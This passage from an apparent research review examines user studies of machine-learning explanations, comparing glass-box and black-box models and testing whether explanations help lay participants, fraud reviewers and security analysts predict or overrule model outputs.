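The best black box and the best glass-box model were within 0.01 of each other in accuracy on both tasks. Bell and colleagues conclude that black boxes can be both the most accurate and the most explainable, partly because one black box, XGBoost, led by seven points on precision in the housing task. However, no participant saw XGBoost. The random forest they saw had the same precision as the decision tree, though it found 77% of the expensive houses, compared with 70% for the tree.

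All these models use named features, so the study compares readable rules with unreadable ones. It doesn't compare features that people defined with features that a network learned.

Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people for each task through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Every participant saw a description of the system and a list showing how important each feature was overall. People who got the tree also saw its diagram, and people who got the linear regression saw its formula. The forest came with either a SHAP chart for individual cases or nothing further. For each of the two models they saw, participants predicted how it would classify one student or house, named its most important feature overall, and rated eight statements about how clear or confusing it was. The survey took about ten minutes.

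### Whether the glass-box models were easier to understand

Participants predicted the outputs of the two kinds of model about equally well (p = 0.296 on both tasks). They named the most important feature slightly more often for the black boxes, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.087 for education and 0.108 for housing). The table shows how many people gave the most common answer to the feature question, which was the right answer for education and apparently for housing too.

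| Display | Education: chose first-year grade | Housing: chose house grade |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with diagram | 65 of 83 (78%) | 20 of 76 (26%) |
| Linear regression with formula | 72 of 77 (94%) | 71 of 84 (85%) |
| Random forest alone | 60 of 69 (87%) | 45 of 72 (63%) |
| Random forest with SHAP | 87 of 91 (96%) | 75 of 88 (85%) |

As with accuracy, a non-significant difference does not show that two things are equal. In education, 92% of answers about the black boxes were right, compared with 86% for the glass-box models. The reported test implies a 95% interval from about zero to 13 percentage points in favour of the black boxes. In housing, the figures would be 75% and 57% if house grade was the correct answer for every model. A gap that large among 160 people should have been significant, so the reported p-value of 0.108 is hard to explain.

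Averaging over each kind of model also hides large differences between models of the same kind. In housing, people predicted the tree's output much better than the forest's when they saw the forest without SHAP (p < 0.001), but with SHAP they predicted the forest's output as well as the tree's or slightly better. In education, they did best with the forest without SHAP and worse when SHAP was added. Each person answered only one prediction question per model, about one of four students or houses, so these reversals may partly reflect which cases people were given.

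The feature question was also easier than it sounds. In the forest-only version, the survey shaded each feature's row, using darker shades for more important features, and included an explanation of the shading. Participants could answer correctly by picking the darkest row.

### The authors' two reasons

Bell and colleagues suggest that glass-box models also have weaknesses. People who saw a tree diagram tended to pick a feature from its top or bottom, even though the importance list was in front of them. For the housing tree, 30 people chose the size of the living area, 24 the size above ground and only 20 the house grade. A feature further down a tree can matter more overall than the one at the top if the tree uses it repeatedly. A linear formula describes the model as a whole, so people have to do the arithmetic themselves to predict a single case.

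The other suggested reason is information overload. About a third of the time, participants reported being confused, and in education those who were confused were much worse at predicting the output. The exception was the forest alone, which came with the least information. But people who find a task hard will probably report confusion and make mistakes no matter how much they have to read. To test for overload, researchers need to vary the amount of information while keeping the model the same.

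### One model, visible or hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They fitted a linear regression that predicts the price of a New York apartment from its floor area and number of bathrooms. Then they built a second version that kept the weights for those two features and added six more features. For the main comparisons, they chose apartments for which both versions predicted the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000.

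Participants saw either the two-feature or the eight-feature version of the model, with its weights visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, began with ten practice apartments. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. One group had no model and only estimated prices.

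People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned that comparison, but the result recurred in a second experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high. This is better evidence of overload than Bell and colleagues had, because people were randomly assigned to see the extra information.

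Understanding the simple model better did not lead people to follow it more closely. Their estimates for ordinary apartments were as far from the predictions of the visible two-feature model as from those of the hidden eight-feature one. On average, their estimates would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

Visible weights also made people worse at noticing a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it predicted far too high a price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than people who could not (p = 0.003), and the second experiment gave the same result. For a less extreme apartment with two bathrooms, the size of the correction did not differ significantly between the two groups.

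The 2021 version of the study offers two explanations. People who could work out the model's high prediction in advance may have stayed close to it in their own estimates, or the weights may have distracted them from the odd layout. The fourth experiment supports the distraction explanation. Participants were not asked to guess the model's prediction, and those who saw the weights still corrected the mistake less. The difference disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual.

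These results concern lay people and a model simple enough to learn from ten examples. No participant received a post-hoc explanation, so the experiments do not show whether SHAP or a heat map would have the same effect. But researchers could use the same approach to compare two classifiers. If they showed analysts only domain names that EXPLAIN and M-ResNet assign to the same family, differences in the analysts' answers could not come from differences in the predicted family.

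### Running a model by hand

Lipton's strict version of simulatability requires people to calculate a model's output, which is harder than guessing it. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to do the calculation for a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. Participants saw the tree as a flow chart and the other two models as worksheets with a blank for each multiplication and sum. The data were artificial and simple enough for every model to classify all the test cases correctly, so accuracy was equal.

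After calculating one answer, participants had to say what the answer would be if one input changed slightly. For the regression and the network, they could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it. The table covers the 930 people who passed an addition test and said they had really tried. Both questions were yes-or-no, so someone guessing would have a 50% chance of getting each one right and a 25% chance of getting both right.

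| Model | Calculated the answer | Answered after a change | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The tree was clearly the easiest. The regression and the network did not differ significantly when people only had to follow the worksheet, but after a change, answers about the network were no better than guesses.

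Slack and colleagues expected people to make more mistakes as a model needed more operations (steps such as a comparison or a multiplication). In their example tree, a short path takes 17 operations and a long one takes 32. They report that accuracy fell as the count rose, but the trend was clear only for trees. The regressions all needed fewer operations than the networks, so the study cannot separate the effect of a longer calculation from that of a different kind of model. People also took longer as the count rose for trees, regressions and networks, and some spent more than half an hour on a network.

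The tree's success here fits Bell and colleagues' housing results, in which people predicted the tree's output better than the output of the linear regression or the forest alone. A tree diagram makes it easy to follow one case to its answer, but hard to tell which feature matters most overall.

Slack and colleagues suggest that people struggle once a model needs more than about 100 operations. EXPLAIN can need 15,480 tests to classify one domain name, so neither it nor M-ResNet could meet the strict standard. To compare the two, researchers would have to ask people to predict the classifiers' outputs instead.

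### Where ratings and performance diverge

In Bell and colleagues' education survey, participants felt they understood the linear regression less well than the tree (p = 0.002) and found it more confusing. Yet 94% of them named its most important feature, compared with 78% for the tree.

The two kinds of measure also gave different results overall. Participants found the glass-box models significantly more confusing than the black boxes on both tasks, but their answers to the test questions did not differ significantly. Bell and colleagues write in their discussion that none of their four measures showed a difference, but their statistics show differences in confusion on both tasks and in perceived understanding on the housing task.

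In the first apartment experiment, people said they were a quarter of a point more confident, on a five-point scale, in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one. Their estimates were equally far from both models' predictions. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

Studies that collect only ratings cannot detect such disagreements. In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) asked medical students to rate explanations from five kinds of algorithm on a seven-point scale. One group of 100 rated models that predict heart disease from 13 patient features, and another group of 101 rated models that look for tumours in brain scans.

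| Algorithm | Heart disease: accuracy | Heart disease: median rating | Brain scans: accuracy | Brain scans: median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63.4% | 4 | 44.5% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 73.9% | 6 | 58.0% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82.3% | 3.5 | 65.7% | 3 |
| Random forest | 77.5% | 5 | 66.0% | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 84.4% | 2 | 89.5% | 2 |

The explainability ratings form three groups, with the tree-based models at the top and the network at the bottom, so Herm and colleagues conclude that explainability does not fall steadily as accuracy rises. But the students did not see equivalent material for each model. The network came with no explanation, so its rating of 2 was predictable. The students also did not see all 100 trees in the forest, which Herm and colleagues think may be why it rated about as well as a single tree.

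The brain-scan models also differed widely in accuracy. The linear regression was less accurate than always answering "no tumour", which would be right 55% of the time. The students did not know how accurate any model was, and they rated the regression's explanation higher than the network's.

Another 98 participants saw the same brain-scan network with different post-hoc explanations. The median rating was 2 without an explanation and 6 when the display either highlighted the area behind the prediction or showed similar scans, compared with 4 for the decision tree on brain scans. Adding either explanation moved the network from the bottom of the ranking to the top, so the ratings seem to depend more on the display than on the kind of model. Herm and colleagues did not test whether the highlighted areas were faithful or whether participants could predict anything from them.

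In *Stop overkilling simple tasks with black-box models and use transparent models instead*, Rizzo, Marcuzzo and colleagues (2023) come closer to the contrast between defined and learned features. They used 927 photographs to sort crates of bananas into four stages of ripeness. Their decision tree used only three features, the average amounts of red, green and blue, and reached 97.2% accuracy. Three neural networks worked from the pixels and reached 93.5%, 97.4% and 99.7%, the last with a vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches and relates them to one another. The tree made almost nine times as many errors as the transformer, but it beat the simplest network and nearly matched the middle one. People from the fruit market graded 75% correctly.

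Rizzo and colleagues then asked 20 people involved in grading bananas which of three explanations was the most informative. For the tree, they showed which region of all possible colours belonged to each stage and where the crate fell. For the transformer, they showed a LIME mask and a SHAP mask over the photograph. Seven people chose the colour regions, three found nothing useful and ten chose one of the masks, although the researchers had looked through the masks themselves and thought the highlighted areas seemed random and uninformative.

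With 20 people, the true share who prefer the colour regions could be anywhere from about 15% to 59%. The question also compared a picture of the tree's whole rule with masks for a single photograph. Seventy percent of respondents said they would give up about 5% of accuracy for a more transparent model. That might sound less attractive if stated as mistakes, since a five-point drop from the transformer's accuracy would mean about 53 wrong crates in every 1,000 instead of 3. The survey did not test whether any of the explanations helped people predict a model's grade.

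### A control group that sees only examples

People may learn some of what they know about a model from examples rather than from the explanation, as in the *Pando* experiment. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) measured this with a network that sorts pictures of two invented animals, which are built from blocks and differ in the position of their legs. The researchers also made colour and block shape partly predictive of the animal. They then changed one attribute at a time and confirmed that the network used both colour and block shape, while the background and the animal's posture had no consistent effect.

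Researchers randomly assigned 240 people to three groups and asked them which of the five attributes were relevant to the network. The control group saw 50 pictures arranged in columns by the network's confidence in each class. A second group saw counterfactuals, which are pictures altered step by step to change the network's answer. A third group saw concepts, which are patterns taken from the network's internal activity and highlighted on example pictures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the 192 people in the analysis.

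| Attribute | Relevant? | Examples only | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | Yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | No | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | No | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| Average | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Counterfactuals were not significantly better overall than plain examples (p = 0.441). Without the control group, 84.5% would have looked like a success for them. Counterfactuals did help people discover the role of colour, which was hard to see in the grid. But the altered pictures also changed the background very slightly, and some people took this as a sign that the background mattered.

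The concepts misled people, who would have done better by guessing. A highlight that covers the whole animal cannot show whether its colour, shape or posture matters, and several participants complained about this. Heat maps of photographs have the same limitation.

The comparison may even have favored the two explanation methods. Sixt and colleagues removed people whose written answers showed that they had seriously misunderstood the task or only copied text. They excluded 9 of the 80 people in the control group, but 18 in the counterfactual group and 21 in the concept group. If the explanations caused some of the misunderstandings, removing these people made the methods look better than they are.

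Bell and colleagues had no group that saw only examples, so some correct answers may have come from common sense, such as a teacher's guess that a student with a poor first-year grade is likely to fail. An examples-only group would also suit a comparison of feature-based and deep learning classifiers, because researchers can make a grid of examples from either model's inputs and outputs. They could show one group banana crates sorted by the tree's grade and another group crates sorted by the transformer's grade, then measure how much each model's explanation adds to the examples. But a grid shows only general patterns, so testing explanations of single decisions still requires a control group that sees the same cases without the explanations.

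## Fraud review and security alerts: measuring whether analysts decide better

An analyst who reviews card payments sees the model's score and must decide whether to let the payment through, so the analyst does not need to predict the model's output. Two experiments tested whether explanations improve analysts' decisions. Both used the same three fraud analysts, retailer, model and explanation methods, but they reached different conclusions.

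### The first fraud experiment

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, worked with an online retailer whose random forest scores each purchase for fraud risk. Software approves purchases with low scores and declines those with high ones, and analysts review the rest.

The three professional analysts judged past purchases in three stages. They saw 200 with only the purchase data, such as the shipping address and the time since the last transaction, and another 200 with the model's score as well. In the last stage, they also saw the six features that had contributed most to the score, in red if they pointed to fraud and in green if they pointed away from it. These explanations came from LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, with 300 purchases for each method. TreeInterpreter follows a case down each tree and credits each feature with the changes it makes to the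 prediction. Half of the purchases were fraudulent.

| Shown to the analysts | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Legitimate purchases declined | Seconds per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
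| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The score made the analysts faster, but their accuracy was barely above chance. Adding explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy, a result the paper's abstract highlights. But the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% threshold Jesus and colleagues used. The explanations also depended heavily on the method. For the same purchase, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared on average less than a quarter of their six features.

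### Repeating the experiment under working conditions

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment in a setting closer to the analysts' normal work. As in the real queue, only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, and analysts could pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 purchases, and two new conditions served as placebos. In one, the "explanation" was a set of randomly chosen features, and in the other it was irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

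They also measured money, because mistakes differ in cost. Their measure, percent dollar regret, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. With the values they chose, it is

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{0.8\,V_{\text{declined}} + 3\,V_{\text{missed}}}{4\,V_{\text{legitimate}}},$$

where $V_{\text{declined}}$ is the total value of legitimate purchases that analysts declined, $V_{\text{missed}}$ the value of fraudulent ones they approved, and $V_{\text{legitimate}}$ the value of all legitimate ones. A legitimate purchase counts four times its price because the customer will probably spend three times as much again later. Declining it has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later business, which gives 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. The weight of 3 for missed fraud covers lost goods, surcharges and the risk of attracting more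 fraud. (The paper prints it as −3, but the formula needs a positive number.)

An analyst who reviews ten $100 purchases, eight of them legitimate, and makes one mistake is 90% accurate whichever purchase the mistake involves. Declining a legitimate purchase costs $80 out of a possible $3,200, or 2.5%, while approving a fraudulent one costs $300, or 9.4%.

| Shown to the analysts | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Revenue lost (PDR) | Passed to a senior | Seconds per purchase |
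|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

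This time the score helped analysts make more correct decisions (p = 0.03) and work faster. Lost revenue did not fall significantly, because the score mainly stopped them from declining legitimate purchases, which is the cheaper mistake. Adding explanations brought no significant improvement, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by 16 and 14 seconds per purchase.

With LIME, analysts made the highest share of correct decisions but also lost the most revenue, so the choice of measure matters. Approving every purchase would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. It would also have lost about 13% of the revenue, assuming fraudulent and legitimate purchases have the same average value.

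The times include a penalty of 600 seconds for each purchase referred to a senior colleague. Without it, the analysts' own time was about 44 seconds with the data only and 38 with the score, so most of the time saved came from fewer referrals. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter added about 10 seconds to the 38, and the two placebos added between 11 and 15. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they reached the placebos, which came last, but the analysts seem to have still been reading them, since the placebos added time too.

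Analysts said they were sure of their decision 12% of the time with the data only, 24% with the score and 36% with LIME. Losses were highest with LIME. Lay users' ratings had also diverged from their performance.

The study provides no evidence that explanations helped, and it does not rule out that they did harm. Analysts caught 49% of fraud with the score alone and about 39% when they also had explanations. Each condition had only about 70 frauds, so the 95% interval for the effect of TreeSHAP is wide, from 27 percentage points less fraud caught to 5 points more. The stages also ran in a fixed order. Analysts approved 72% of purchases in the first condition and 86% in the placebo conditions, so they may have become more lenient as the experiment went on, whatever they were shown.

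### Why the conclusion changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion "drastically different" from the earlier one. This is truer of the score than of the explanations. The score lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by 6 in the second, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on the score in either. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier paper as reporting a significant gain from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues write in that paper that the gain was not significant.

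The share of fraud in a sample affects accuracy even if the analysts behave exactly the same. If they had made errors at the second experiment's rates on a sample that was half fraudulent, they would have been right 65% of the time with the data only and 69% with the score. The score would still have helped, so the change in the share of fraud cannot by itself explain the reversal. With explanations, they would have been right only 64–65% of the time. Explanations that look harmless when 15% of purchases are fraudulent would have appeared to lower accuracy by about four points.

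In a longer preprint of the same study, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) suggest that the share of fraud also changed how the analysts behaved. People who expect little fraud may do badly when half the cases are fraudulent, and in the first experiment the analysts missed around two thirds of the fraud or more. This explanation is plausible but untested. The second experiment changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the difference in results, and some of that difference may be due to chance.

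Amarasinghe and colleagues based their experiment on four requirements for a realistic test, which some of them had set out in 2020:

1. Participants do the real task, and researchers score it by what the organisation is trying to achieve.
2. The data come from the place where people will use the system, with their usual mess and their usual mix of cases.
3. The participants are the people who do this work and have the expertise for it.
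4. The design can isolate the effect of the explanation, with suitable control conditions, enough cases and a sound statistical analysis.

The fourth is easy to miss. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a study in which five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen better when they had a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than when they had neither. The study didn't test the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions may account for all of the improvement.

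The main weakness of Amarasinghe and colleagues' own experiment is that it had only three analysts, the only ones available for this work. The results describe that team well but are a poor guide to other teams. In interviews, one analyst described abandoning explanations that made no sense and working faster as a result, while another read and double-checked them. In such a small group, one person's habits can change the average a lot. Still, the researchers confirmed the slowdown with a regression that allowed for differences between the three analysts.

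The analysts also saw only purchases with middling model scores. Explanations of such scores may contain little useful information, and the same methods might help more when the score is clearly high or low.

### Security analysts and four styles of explanation

Security analysts similarly decide which alerts to investigate. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, gave simulated alerts to 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. An AI system made a recommendation for each alert, and participants decided whether it was a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive. Each participant judged 16 alerts, four with each style of explanation.

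| Style of explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Mental workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Changed their decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual ("if the source address were not on a threat list …") | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Confidence bar with reasoning on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

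Each style received 96 decisions. If the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the 17-point gap between the best and worst styles would run from 5 to 29 points. The sample is therefore large enough to suggest that a bare confidence bar is worse than a bar with reasoning behind it, but far too small to measure the difference precisely. The four-point gap between the two best styles could easily be chance, as Rajhans acknowledges.

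The paper's statistics look stronger than this. It reports F = 18.4 for accuracy, where F compares the differences between styles with the remaining variation in people's scores. Each person saw only four alerts per style, so scores move in steps of 25 points, and ordinary variation of that size would give an F of about 3. An F of 18.4 requires participants to have scored almost identically. That could happen if everyone saw the same alerts with the same style and some of those alerts were very easy, but then the differences in accuracy between styles might come only from the alerts.

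The experiment had no condition without an explanation or without the AI system, so it can rank the four styles but can't show that any of them helps. Rajhans also does not report how often the AI was right, which readers need to know to interpret the scores the paper calls "trust calibration". Trust is well calibrated when people trust a system that is right and doubt one that is wrong. The questionnaire measured only how much participants trusted the system, and a high score would be a bad sign if the recommendations were poor. The results also don't separate the professionals from the students, apart from a remark that novices trusted the written reasoning too readily.

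*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) avoids some of these problems. It randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups, each with 25 emails to sort. The first group received the emails in random order. The second received them in an order based on an AI agent's verdicts, but didn't know this. The third received the same order and also saw the verdicts, each with a short rationale. Comparing the last two groups separates the benefit of a well-sorted queue from that of the visible AI output. Because the third group saw verdicts and rationales together, isolating the effect of the rationales would take a fourth group that sees only the verdicts.

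### An "analyst-only" condition with explanations in it

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that selects which measurements of network traffic to show for each alert. The assistant displays SHAP evidence for and against each type of attack but never recommends an answer, partly because people can come to rely too heavily on recommendations. The 13 participants classified four alerts in each of three conditions, and only one had ever used an intrusion detection system.

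In the "analyst-only" condition, participants saw all the measurements and were right 65.4% of the time. When the assistant shortened the list of measurements, accuracy rose to 86.5% and the time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. The analyst-only condition appears to have included SHAP explanations despite its name, since participants rated their trust in the explanations there and reported using them heavily. The comparison therefore measures the value of a shorter list and provides little evidence on whether explanations help.

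The gain was also measured on very few alerts. Each condition had an easy attack, an easy harmless event, a false alarm and an attack that is easy to miss. Analysts gave 11 more correct answers out of 52 with the shorter list, and seven of those 11 were on the false alarms, which nobody had classified correctly with the full list. These two conditions included only two false alarms in total, so different examples might have given a different result.

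In the third condition, participants could bring the hidden measurements back. Their accuracy fell to 65.4% again, and nobody recognised the false alarm. But this condition always came last and used different alerts, so tiredness or a harder alert may explain these results.

### Why explanations fit badly into analysts' work

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 87 studies of AI for sorting alerts and found that only nine had evidence from real operations. Drawing on an earlier survey, they name three obstacles to explanations: they are poorly integrated with analysts' existing tools, their format does not match the concepts analysts work with, and producing them slows down a live investigation.

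The format problem affects feature-based classifiers too, since features such as EXPLAIN's randomness tests are not concepts that analysts use. The fraud analysts asked how the highlighted features related to their team's past decisions and how accurate similar explanations had been. A list of six features doesn't provide either piece of information, whichever model produces it.

Explanations that resemble an analyst's own notes may do better. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's security centre and built an AI agent that gathers evidence about an alert and drafts the report. They presented the evidence in the form an analyst would produce by hand and later added screenshots of the pages the agent had looked up. Analysts reused the agent's output in over 90% of the tickets they handled with it, which the researchers attribute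 mainly to the output being easy to check. However, analysts chose when to use the agent, and a reused report can still be wrong. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), crime analysts also often checked AI suggestions with their traditional methods.

Experts may judge an explanation mostly by whether it agrees with them. Han and Ektefaie (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, had computer science students and doctors assess explanations in three subject areas, so that each area had both experts and lay people. Lay people's trust depended on how faithful the explanations were, and experts' trust on how well the explanations matched what they already knew. An expert who judges this way might reject a faithful explanation of a model that relies on a shortcut, which would be a good outcome, but might also accept an unfaithful explanation that hides the shortcut.

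### Following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong

An explanation can make analysts agree with a model more often without making them more accurate. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, the accuracy of the analyst and model together is

$$\text{team accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w),$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy, $r$ is how often the analyst follows it when it is right and $w$ is how often the analyst follows it when it is wrong.

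Suppose a model classifies 100 alerts and gets 80 right. The table shows an invented result for the same analyst with and without an explanation.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right | 72 of 80 | 77 of 80 |
| Follows the model when it is wrong | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Agreement with the model | 80% | 93% |
| Team accuracy | 84% | 81% |

With the explanation, the analyst accepts the model's answer more often, whether the model is right or wrong. The analyst makes five fewer needless corrections but also eight fewer necessary ones, so the team gets three more alerts wrong. A study that measured only agreement or trust would report a success. A study that compared the assisted analyst with the model alone might too, since the analyst's 81% is still better than the model's 80%.

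With the same habits and a model that is 95% accurate, the explanation would raise team accuracy from 88.5% to 92.4%. It would make no difference if the model were right about 86% of the time. An explanation can help with one classifier and do harm with another just because the second makes more mistakes. So a user study that compares kinds of classifier has to match their accuracy on the cases people see.

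None of the experiments with fraud or security analysts varied the kind of model. Both fraud experiments explained one random forest, which Jesus and colleagues were not allowed to change, and Amarasinghe and colleagues leave glass-box models to future work. Rajhans varied only the style of explanation, and Singh and colleagues the amount of information shown. These studies show how to test an explanation on people at work, but they contain no evidence on whether analysts decide better with a feature-based classifier than with a deep learning one.

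To provide such evidence, researchers would have to record $r$ and $w$ separately for each classifier. Rajhans measured how often people changed their minds, but that rate combines the two, because a person can change a wrong decision to a right one or the reverse. It also helps to know whether analysts can find the model's errors. In the invented example, the analyst finds 12 of the 20 errors without an explanation and only four with one. In the fraud experiments, the model gave a score in the uncertain range, rather than a recommendation, for the purchases that analysts saw. Researchers would have to define what counts as following such a score before they could measure reliance on it.

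Measurements of analysts' time should include everything the explanation causes them to do. Ndichu and colleagues propose comparing the time a task takes by hand with the time it takes with AI, which includes waiting for the output, checking it, switching between tools and doing whatever work remains. They divide the first time by the second. If an alert takes 60 seconds by hand, and the four parts take 5, 30, 10 and 20 seconds, the ratio is 60/65, so the assistance has slowed the analyst down.

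### What analysts need and what developers need

Analysts cannot change the model and have about a minute to decide each case. An explanation helps them if it shows where to look or when to doubt the score. Developers can spend days on thousands of explanations, looking for faults in the model or features it lacks, as in the repair that let EXPLAIN use hyphens. The right test for developers is whether explanations help them find more faults and improve the model. Jesus and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate an explanation method with its intended users on those users' task, so success with one group does not carry over to the other.

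In the first fraud experiment, for example, LIME's explanations used only 34 of the 111 features, and one feature appeared in nearly 90% of them. This repetition is tedious for an analyst who reads many explanations, and the analysts rated LIME the least helpful for deciding quickly. A developer has reason to investigate the repetition, because either the forest depends heavily on one feature or LIME is misrepresenting the forest. TreeInterpreter's most common feature appeared in 45% of its explanations of the same forest, which gives some reason to suspect LIME.

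Developers also depend more on faithfulness than analysts do. An unfaithful highlight can still help an analyst, but a developer who follows one will fix something that wasn't broken. Explanations can include only the features the model has, so if analysts keep catching fraud through a clue that is not among the 111 features, no explanation of the forest will reveal it. Developers will learn of it only by asking the analysts why they overruled the score.

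## What the cases share and the study design they support

The fraud experiments showed explanations to professionals but used only one model. Most of the other cases compared models or explanation methods but did not involve users. The table lists what each of the seven cases did.

| Case | Accuracy matched? | Both kinds explained? | Test of faithfulness | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names: building EXPLAIN | Nearly: 1.8 points of F1 apart, no margin set | Neither | None | None |
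| Heart-attack screening | Yes, within a margin fixed in advance | Glass-box model and XGBoost, but no neural network | Comparison with the glass-box model's exact feature ranking | None |
| Review texts | No: BERT led the SVM by 3.2 to 11.4 points | Yes, in the same units | None | None |
| Domain names: deleting characters | Nearly: 1.2 points apart after EXPLAIN's repair, no margin set | Network only | Deletion of characters | None |
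| Thirteen tabular datasets | No: AUC of 0.917 against 0.900, no margin set | Black boxes only, all with named features | Rebuilding the predictions | None |
| Public-policy predictions | Partly: best models within 0.01 in accuracy but up to 7 points apart in precision | Glass-box models and a random forest, but no neural network | None | 336 people who work in education or real estate |
| Fraud review and security alerts | No comparison of models | One random forest in the fraud experiments | None | Three fraud analysts, with security analysts in separate experiments |

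### What recurs and where the cases conflict

No case showed users explanations of both a feature-based classifier and a network trained on raw input. Three cases tested faithfulness and two had participants, but none did both. We therefore don't know whether the SHAP charts in the housing survey described the forest accurately, or whether integrated gradients, which did well in the deletion tests, would help an analyst.

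In some cases, all the models being compared also shared a flaw. The heart-attack models all relied on an angina diagnosis, and Bell and colleagues found a similar leak in their school data. Two features, absences and failures, covered all three school years, including the one the models had to predict. The researchers could not separate the years and kept both features, reasoning that the leak helped glass-box and black-box models alike. That reasoning justifies comparing the models' accuracy but not their explanations, because participants may have learned reasons based on information a school would not yet have when it chose whom to tutor.

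The sharpest conflict is over which model to deploy. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that any decision with stakes high enough to need an explanation needs a glass-box model. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that an organisation can keep its black box and explain it afterwards. But by their own theory, curves drawn from a black box leave out its interactions, as does an additive model fitted directly to the data. Users lose the same information either way, so the black box is worth keeping only if interactions make it more accurate. Both conclusions may be right for the data behind them, because interactions seem to give the black box an advantage on the 13 tabular datasets but not on the heart-attack survey, where the glass-box model had terms for pairs of features.

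Lai and colleagues found that LIME made different models look more alike, and in the heart-attack study, LIME misranked almost a fifth of feature pairs even for a model that was a sum of curves. Some of the similarity may therefore come from LIME making the same errors on each model. A comparison using only LIME would probably understate any difference between a feature-based classifier and a network.

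SHAP helped people predict the forest's output in the housing survey but did not measurably improve fraud analysts' decisions. These results are compatible because predicting a model's output is a different task from knowing when to overrule it. Testing how well people predict a model's output therefore cannot replace testing analysts' decisions.

### Cleaning the data and fixing the margin

Domain names are a good subject for the missing comparison. The two classifiers already perform similarly, the labels come from known algorithms, and Drichel and colleagues identify the intended users as security analysts who look for false positives and false negatives.

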